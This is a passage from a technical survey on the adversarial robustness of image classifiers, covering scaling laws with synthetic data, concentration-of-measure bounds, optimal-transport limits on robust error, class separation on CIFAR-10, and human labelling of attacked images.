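The fit showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. With good synthetic images, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, extra computation was better used on a larger network. A network with 79 million parameters, sized according to the fit, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network that had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of computation. The largest run trained on 500 million synthetic samples, about 300 million of them distinct, mixed with real CIFAR-10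 images at a ratio of seven to one. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. People scored about the same on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve to nearly a billion times more computation.

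Such a long extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without the term E. For one of their best generators, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the floor of about 0.55 that the other fits gave for the same images. The agreement with human performance makes a plateau near 90% more believable, but the experiments did not come close to that level. The compute estimate also applies only to this family of networks and this training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and architectures to lower it.

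### Why generated images help

Additional training images can improve robustness even without labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error on unaltered images and how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and training on unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

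Training images can also be generated instead of collected. All the top adversarially robust models in the RobustBench ranking use generated images, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call them arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a network trained only on generated images.

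The gain from generated images is surprising because, in the standard recipe, the diffusion model learns from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and sees no other real pictures. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a generator on them. Generated images raised robust accuracy to 73.71%, so the original 50,000 must have contained enough information to exceed 50 or 60%, and ordinary adversarial training must have left much of it unused. The apparent shortage of data is therefore partly a lack of methods that use data well, and we cannot tell from CIFAR-10 results alone how much a larger set of real photographs would add.

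Huang and colleagues found that the generator's internal features, as well as the images it produces, can help train a robust classifier. They trained the classifier so that its features for an attacked image resembled the generator's features for the original. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when the classifier was already training on generated images. On their own, the generator's features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network's, but gave much less robustness than adversarial training.

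### Progress since the 2024 estimate

The record on CIFAR-10 has risen by only about 1.6 points since Bartoldson and colleagues' best run. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% with the same WideResNet-94-16 design. Its gain came from MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, so the result does not test the scaling laws.

Robustness to other kinds of attack also improves steadily but slowly with model size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of about 13 percentage points in the average success rate of random changes, masks and image corruptions. These attacks do not search for the worst perturbation, so the figure probably overstates how much size alone helps against a determined attacker. In a case study of spam text classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*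 (2026) found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew more slowly than model size.

Another option is to run more computation when the system is in use. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from relatively little extra computation, but only when training has prepared the model to benefit from it.

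## Why a small error rate can put an error near every input

Even the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabel some unaltered images. Several theorists have argued that a few such errors are enough to produce adversarial examples, whatever the classifier's design or training. They rely on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that nearly all points lie close to any set that is not tiny. If that set is the inputs a classifier mislabels, nearly every input is close to one of them.

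### Why nearly all points are close to a large set

Take a sphere of radius 1 and mark its northern half. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the marked half and all points within 0.05 of it make up 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, they make up at least 98.6%. This follows from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use for the share of an n-dimensional sphere within a distance ε of one half:

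share ≥ 1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

A point on the sphere has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. Nearly all points therefore lie very close to the equator, and a short step takes those in the southern half into the northern half.

An isoperimetric inequality extends this to errors of any shape. Of all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap (the piece that a flat plane cuts off) grows least when we add every point within ε of it. If the same share of errors is arranged in any other way, at least as much of the sphere lies within ε of an error.

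### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply this geometry to noisy images. Take a correctly labelled image and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Suppose that the classifier mislabels a share μ of such noisy copies, and that its errors form a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. It exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to μ gives

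d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the error rate under noise is μ = 1% and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each dimension, the distance to the nearest error is d ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier therefore correctly classifies 99% of inputs with random changes of about that length, but fails on a well-chosen change 24 times shorter. In three dimensions, the typical length of the noise would be only 0.17, so an error at distance 0.23 would not be surprising.

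| Share of noisy copies mislabelled (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. To keep errors beyond the usual L2 limit on perturbations of 0.5, the classifier would have to mislabel fewer than one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

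The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

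Results for individual images can differ a good deal from the formula's prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. For that error rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

For the original image, then, the formula is a prediction whose accuracy depends on the shape of the boundary. For the noisy copies, a theorem guarantees that at least half lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the errors have. The original can be much farther from an error than its copies are. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.71 away from the original. At σ = 0.1 it still mislabels about 1% of the noisy copies, and a typical copy is only about 0.16 from an error.

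Ford and colleagues found that all five networks they tested were already close to the theorem's limit on noisy images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the distance to errors mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

These results suggest that adversarial examples do not require a strangely shaped boundary. But if the boundary is nearly flat, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error measure the same thing, so neither explains why the boundary is so close. Training on noisy images does not answer this question either. With noise of σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

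The connection makes accuracy in noise an easy check on defences. Several defences that only masked a network's gradients left it no more accurate in noise than an undefended network.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies the effect using a simple invented task where the right answer is known exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. The classes do not overlap, and a perfect classifier only has to measure the point's distance from the centre.

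"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct label never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when the task had fewer than 100 dimensions.

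Their theorem says that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

In 500 dimensions, the theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error to 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and to only 0.23 when it is one in ten million. Sixty networks, with three designs and training sets of different sizes, were measured repeatedly during training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theorem's limit.

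One of the designs shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors everywhere. It computes a weighted sum of squares,

α_1z_1² + α_2z_2² + … + α_500z_500²,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, and a random point spreads them fairly evenly, so the sum comes out close to the average of the α's. Individual α's can be badly wrong as long as the average is right. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 were out of range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attacker moves the point towards the directions in which α is too large until the sum passes 1.

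With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network got every α right and had no adversarial examples, so high dimension alone did not make the task impossible. But when Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further, errors returned within 1,000 steps. The further training lowered the average loss but made the worst case worse.

### Other data with the same property

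Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a similar result for every concentrated space. Suppose that, in some space, any set of at least half the inputs covers more than 1 − μ of them once everything within a distance b is added. If a classifier with error rate μ had at least half of the inputs further than b from every error, adding everything within b of that half would cover more than 1 − μ of the inputs. The remainder would be too small to hold all the errors, so at least one error would be within b of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs must therefore lie within b of an error. Adding everything within b of those inputs again covers more than 1 − μ of the space, so nearly every input lies within 2b of an error when μ is small.

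One example is data whose values are statistically independent of each other. For inputs with n such values, the share that an attacker can turn into errors by changing at most b values is at least

1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ.

If each input has 3,072 values and the error rate is 1%, changing 169 values (5.5%) is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs, provided the attacker may set those values freely. This example does not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The paper leaves open whether photographs are concentrated in some other way.

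In Daniely's theorem about random convolutional networks, the concentrated space is the space of rotations.

### Limits for classifiers that make no errors

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) distinguishes theorems that assume the classifier makes some ordinary errors from theorems that apply even to a classifier that makes none. In the second kind, an adversarial example is any nearby input that the classifier labels differently from the original, even if the true class also changes there and the new label is correct.

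Shafahi and colleagues' theorem needs no ordinary errors. It covers images whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and it assumes that no class packs its images too densely. Let U be a class's highest density, compared with images spread evenly over the whole space. If the classifier assigns at most half of the space to that class, then the share of the class's images that it mislabels, or that an attacker can change within an L2 distance ε, is at least

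1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The other labels cover at least half of the space, so nearly every point is close to a point with one of those labels. The remaining points fill so little volume that the class cannot fit within it unless its density is enormous.

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 the share is at least 93%. But U grows very quickly as images become less evenly spread. If every colour value in a class stays within one half of its range, U is at least 2^3,072. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, not much less than the distance between two images of random noise.

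Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging digits does not make a linear classifier easier to fool, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for every possible classifier. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block doubles the L2 change needed to fool all of them, but it also doubles the image's L2 norm, so the change stays the same size relative to the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction. Networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, even though the two kinds of image have about the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data and the attacker.

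Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator produces each image from a list of d independent normal numbers, and that its output changes by at most L times the change in that list. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share whose label changes within an L2 distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches the list's, a typical image is about √d long. With d = 10,000 and L = 1, a change of 2% of the image's length would be enough.

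Under the same assumptions, if two classifiers rarely disagree on unaltered images, most images have a single small perturbation that changes the label each classifier assigns. This would account for why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data, which is hard to explain by overfitting. However, the theorem proves only that such a perturbation exists, whereas in experiments a perturbation made for one network often fools another without any search for a shared one.

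For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with d = 100. Their bound implies that at least a quarter of images can be made to change label by a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length, or about 2.8 for a typical picture. A perturbation of only 0.2%, a fiftieth of that, was enough to fool an adversarially trained network, and the bound does not explain why such a small change sufficed.

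### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people still recognise about nine in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images. A theorem that covers every classifier also covers human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people really do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. However, nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system, so people are normally shown perturbations designed to fool a network, which limits the evidence that they resist small perturbations in general.

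Measurements also suggest that photographs are less spread out than most of the theorems require. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways in CIFAR-10 and about 20 in ImageNet. Concentration is much weaker in so few dimensions. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 4% of the radius. In 20 dimensions, the limit is about half the radius.

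A perturbation can also move an image out of the thin region where natural images lie, and the ordinary error rate doesn't cover inputs outside that region. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested how much this matters on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between classes and practically unlimited training data. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. When the attack was restricted to inputs that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of the rest were close to the true boundary. Ordinary errors therefore don't explain why nearly every input in that task had an adversarial example nearby. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, the attack found errors even among inputs that the task could produce.

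### Measuring concentration on real images

Researchers can also estimate concentration directly from a dataset by searching for a set that contains at least a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within distance ε. If a classifier made all its errors inside that set, images further than ε from it would be safe. Concentration therefore does not rule out a robust accuracy equal to the share of safe images.

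MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a simple error set by placing a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation, cutting off 1% of the images. The average L2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, robustness can therefore improve a great deal without a lower error rate.

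In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for estimating concentration by searching through combinations of boxes or balls. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of images and shapes grow together. In most settings, they found a large gap between the limit on robustness and what the best defences of the time achieved.

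*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces, which need about a tenth as many images for a stable estimate. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the estimated limit that concentration places on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. The best defences reach only about 75%, so concentration cannot be the main reason they fall short.

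The estimate does not show that any training method could reach 93%, because the half-space is only a possible place for errors, and a real classifier's errors may be scattered among the other images. The estimate also does not contradict Ford and colleagues' findings, since random noise is concentrated even when photographs are not. The theorems that start from ordinary errors set a limit only while errors remain and the data are concentrated. The other theorems do not require errors, but they make stronger assumptions about how images are spread. At the usual budget, defences on CIFAR-10 seem to have considerable room to improve before they reach any such limit.

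## Whether the classes themselves have a clear boundary

The classes themselves may rule out a robust classifier, even where high-dimensional geometry allows one. Some pictures of cats and dogs could be so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same image without exceeding the limit on how much each may be changed.

### Counting unavoidable errors

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack. If an attacker can move each image by up to ε, two images from different classes can be moved to the same point when they are at most 2ε apart. A classifier can then get at most one of them right. The number of unavoidable errors is the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using any image twice.

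Suppose that each picture is a single number, that ε is 0.6, and that the data consist of six pictures:

- cats at 0, 3 and 5;
- dogs at 4, 6 and 10.

The attacker can make two pictures identical if they are at most 1.2 apart. The cat at 3 is close enough to the dog at 4, and the cat at 5 is close enough to the dogs at 4 and 6. When a cat and a dog are made identical, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. At most two such pairs can be formed without using a picture twice, by pairing 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. Every classifier therefore fails on at least two of the six pictures, and the lowest possible error under attack is 33%.

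A classifier that labels pictures below 4.5 "cat" and those above it "dog" reaches this limit. It mislabels the dog at 4 and the cat at 5 even without an attack, but no allowed change affects its labels for the other four. Another classifier could label all six unaltered pictures correctly by switching labels at 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Four of the pictures would then be only 0.5 from a boundary, and its error under attack would be 67%. A classifier for these data therefore cannot maximise both accuracy and robustness. With a budget of 0.4, however, no two pictures could be altered to become identical, and the second classifier would be perfectly robust.

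The general version uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Pairing two images costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 if not. If C is the lowest average cost of pairing off two equally common classes, the lowest possible error is

(1 − C) / 2.

In the example, the three pairs have values of 0, 0 and 1, so C is 1/3 and the lowest error is again 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches this limit. Unlike the theorems about concentration, theirs requires no assumption about how the images are spread or how many ordinary errors a classifier makes.

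### Limits measured on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used the classes numbered 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10, and found similar results for other pairs.

For L∞ changes, the unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On the other two datasets, this error was almost always zero below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

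They also compared the limit for L2 changes with the performance of adversarially trained networks. The networks fell further behind the limit as the attacker's budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the budget at which even the best possible classifier can only guess is much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 classes are therefore better separated, so overlap between these images cannot explain why the networks did worst on CIFAR-10.

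A sample tends to underestimate the unavoidable error, because the best classifier for that sample can exploit gaps that further images would fill. An unavoidable error of zero on 4,000 images therefore does not prove that it is zero for all images of cats and horses.

With more than two classes, counting pairs can also underestimate the minimum error. Suppose an attacker can turn a cat, a dog and a horse into the same image. The probabilities a classifier assigns to the three classes for that image add up to at most 1, so it can guarantee each correct class a probability of only 1/3, which makes the minimum error 67%. Checking only pairs would give a minimum error of 50%, because two classes can each have a probability of 1/2 without their total exceeding 1.

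*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses constraints of this kind. Each image has a guaranteed probability ψ for its correct class, and the values of ψ must add up to at most 1 for any images of different classes that can meet at one point. Earlier work had found the lowest error rate for several classes, and the paper extends the calculation to other losses, including cross-entropy, −log ψ, which most networks minimise during training. In the example with three animals, the lowest average cross-entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10, whereas considering only pairs would give log 2 ≈ 0.69. On a sample of 200 MNIST digits from four classes, considering triples as well as pairs raised the bound, but made little difference at small budgets.

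### Distances between classes

A simpler test of the same question is to measure how far apart the classes are. Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest images with different labels. The table gives the L∞ distances, and its last column divides the smaller distance by the budget.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Smallest distance / ε |
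|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Restricted ImageNet contains pictures from a subset of the ImageNet classes. An attacker could make two images of different classes identical only if the value in the last column were 2 or less, and at these budgets it is always higher.

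Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of training images from the figures. SVHN contains one photograph twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet contains three pictures labelled both as a cat and as a dog. They also excluded a few very noisy images. Every classifier must get one copy of each duplicate wrong, but there are so few that they barely affect accuracy.

With gaps this wide, labelling each input by its nearest class is both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for such a classifier. Let 2r be the smallest distance between any two classes, and give class i the score

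f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r.

The class with the lowest score becomes the label. The proof that this works is short:

1. For an unaltered image, the score of the correct class is 0, and every other score is at least 2r/r = 2.
2. Moving the image by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s. Each score therefore changes by at most s/r, which makes f a Lipschitz function with constant 1/r.
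3. If s is less than r, the score of the correct class stays below 1 and every other score stays above 1, so the label stays correct.

For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106. A perturbation of 8/255 changes each score by at most 0.30, so the correct class scores at most 0.30 and every other class at least 1.70. A robust classifier for these images therefore does not need a precisely placed boundary.

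### Why such a classifier can be hard to learn

A learner that measures distances only to the training images, rather than to every possible image of each class, gives each new picture the label of the closest training image. A new picture of a cat may well be closest to a training image of a dog, even if large distances separate the two classes. Any collection of photographs that all differ greatly from one another would have large distances between classes, even with random labels. However, Yang and colleagues found smaller minimum distances after assigning labels at random, so the real labels follow distance to some extent.

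The measurements also cover only images that someone has collected. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was closer than 0.22 to a training image of another class, so probably fewer than about three in 10,000 new images would be that close. But the 50,000 training images are a tiny sample of all possible pictures, and closer pairs may exist among the rest. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new data.

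To check whether a neural network can represent a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, researchers trained networks with access to the test sets. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.99% for CIFAR-10 and 99.90% for SVHN. When trained without the CIFAR-10 test images, the same architecture reached 43.5% with plain adversarial training and at most 48.6% with TRADES, under a ten-step attack. The network's design therefore does not prevent robustness on these images, but the experiment does not show that a network could learn to be robust on images it has not seen.

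Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and often reduces overfitting. With the most robust version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points. About three quarters of that reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%, and it fell slightly when they added dropout to plain adversarial training.

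"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that current training methods, rather than the data, cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The distances it measures between images of different classes support this for the photographs in the datasets. However, those distances don't cover attacked images, in which people may no longer see the original class.

### Attacked images that people relabel

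Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the unaltered ones, noting each time whether their confidence was high or low. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. If the people also labelled all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau predicted by the scaling laws for adversarial training.

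The attack did not cause all of the people's errors. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, so they must have mislabelled some of those too.

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard for whether the original label still fitted. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had created a recognisable picture of another class. The others no longer showed any clear object.

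| Correct under attack | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both figures by about six points, so the gap between people and the network remains about 17 points. Labels that no longer fit their images explain why a perfect score is unattainable, but not why the network does worse than people.

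The study was small, and all three people in it belonged to the research team. It could also have missed invalid images, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, and nobody looked at the 7,371 images on which it failed. The result probably also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks fooled them more easily.

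### Networks that ignore real changes

Robust accuracy counts a network as correct if it keeps the original label for an altered input, even when people would now label that input differently. This rewards networks for ignoring changes that alter the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a small change that alters the true class but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

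Suppose again that a picture is a single number, and that people see a cat below 0.4 and a dog above 0.4. The dataset contains only cats at 0.2 and dogs at 0.8. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 labels all of them correctly and keeps those labels under any change smaller than 0.3, which is the best possible result on these data. But if an attacker moves a cat from 0.2 to 0.45, people see a dog and the classifier still labels it a cat.

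A boundary at 0.4 would match people's labels everywhere, but adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 would penalise it for giving the picture at 0.45 a different label from the original. Nothing in the dataset shows that 0.4 is the right place. The distance formula of Yang and colleagues would also put the boundary at 0.5, halfway between the classes.

Tramèr and colleagues trace this failure to overly robust features in standard datasets, meaning patterns that still predict the original label after a change large enough to alter the true class. For leading networks, some adversarially trained and some with certificates of robustness, they found small perturbations that left the networks' answers unchanged but led human labellers to choose a different class. For the certified networks, the certificate guaranteed that the original answer, now wrong, would not change. Defences against ordinary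 adversarial examples made the networks less accurate on these images.

Higher robust accuracy is therefore an improvement only where changes within the budget preserve the class. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' figures suggest that this condition fails for at least 7% of images. A network that scored 100% would have to disagree with people on those images, and a larger budget would make the problem worse.

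### The cost of robustness when the boundary is known

Suppose a learner knew exactly how likely each class is for every possible input. The best classifier for unaltered inputs would always choose the more likely class, but a different classifier may do better under attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved this problem for two classes with normally distributed inputs. For example, let each input consist of 101 numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first number averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the other hundred average 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats. The attacker may change every number by 0.2.

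| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all 101 numbers) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack (uses only the first number) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The attacker can erase the average difference between the classes in the hundred weaker numbers, so the best robust classifier ignores them, even though they are very useful when nobody attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that linear classifiers are optimal for this kind of data, so a neural network could not improve on the lowest error in either column.

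Two papers from late 2026 study boundaries of more general shapes. *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the boundary of the best robust classifier and the ideal boundary, for two classes and classifiers of any complexity. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The second bound is much larger when ε is small.

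A rough calculation in two dimensions shows why corners matter:

1. Inputs within ε of the boundary are open to attack, so a shorter boundary leaves fewer of them vulnerable.
2. Cutting off the tip of a corner, up to a distance s from its point, shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s. The vulnerable area shrinks by about ε × s.
3. The classifier now mislabels the tip, which has an area of about s². So close to the boundary, one class is only slightly likelier than the other, by about s, so the ordinary error rises by about s³.
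4. The cut is worthwhile as long as s³ is smaller than ε × s, which means that s is smaller than √ε.

If an attacker can move an input by ε = 0.01, the robust boundary can move away from a corner by √ε = 0.1, which is ten times as far.

An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072 this is 0.9985, which is practically no limit. The orders of the new bounds do not depend on d, although their constants typically grow with it. The theorem for finite data also needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. Even if images have only 28 effective dimensions, as Prach and Lampert estimated for CIFAR-10, that is 10⁴² examples for ε = 0.1.

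A displaced boundary causes few errors if few inputs lie near it. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, bound the error itself. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the ideal classifier's error without one. The difference is at most the sum of two quantities, and at least half of it:

- the extra error that the classifier makes on unaltered inputs;
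- the share of inputs from which an attacker can reach a different predicted label.

The boundary's shape matters because it forces a choice between these two kinds of error. Suppose the likelier class changes in a small patch of width h. A classifier can ignore the patch and mislabel some ordinary inputs, or keep it and leave inputs near its edges open to attack. If class probabilities change at a steady rate, ignoring the patch adds about h² to the error, while keeping it adds about ε. A robust classifier should therefore ignore patches narrower than about √ε, the same scale as at corners.

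The total cost depends on how many such patches there can be. Zhang and colleagues describe this with two numbers. The first, β, measures how smoothly the class probabilities vary in the least smooth direction. It is 1 if they change at a limited rate, and lower if they can change more abruptly. The second, α, is larger when fewer inputs have nearly equal class probabilities. For the worst distribution of a given type, the unavoidable cost is of order

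ε^(β(1 + α)/(β + 1)) if αβ < 1, and ε if αβ > 1.

With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this gives 10% for β = 0.5, about 3% for β = 1 and 1% for β = 3. More data cannot reduce this term, because it remains even when the distribution is known. Greater smoothness in the other directions makes learning easier but does not change the term's order.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how the penalty grows if a classifier must stay close to the ideal accuracy on unaltered inputs. The table applies their formula to α = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, again omitting constants and assuming plenty of data.

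| Extra error allowed without an attack | Extra error under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points or less | 10 points |
| 1 point | 4.6 points |
| 3.2 points or more | 3.2 points |

With limited data, the conflict between accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under attack can be mild. In one example, requiring the best possible accuracy on unaltered inputs multiplies the extra error under attack by about n^(1/24), where n is the number of training inputs. For a million inputs, that is a factor of 1.8.

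These losses of accuracy arise because the theorem assumes that inputs fill the whole space, right up to the boundary. Photographs seem to be different, since Yang and colleagues found gaps between the CIFAR-10 classes several times as wide as the perturbation budget. A boundary inside such a gap doesn't reduce accuracy, because no input is close enough for an attacker to push across it. Unavoidable losses of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in clean accuracy in defended CIFAR-10 models.

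## Where trained networks place their boundaries

The gaps between CIFAR-10 classes are wide enough for a boundary to stay well away from every training image, but ordinary training puts the boundary very close to nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about its shape. It could surround many small pockets of misclassified inputs, closely follow the thin region where natural images lie, or enclose class regions that spread through almost all of input space.

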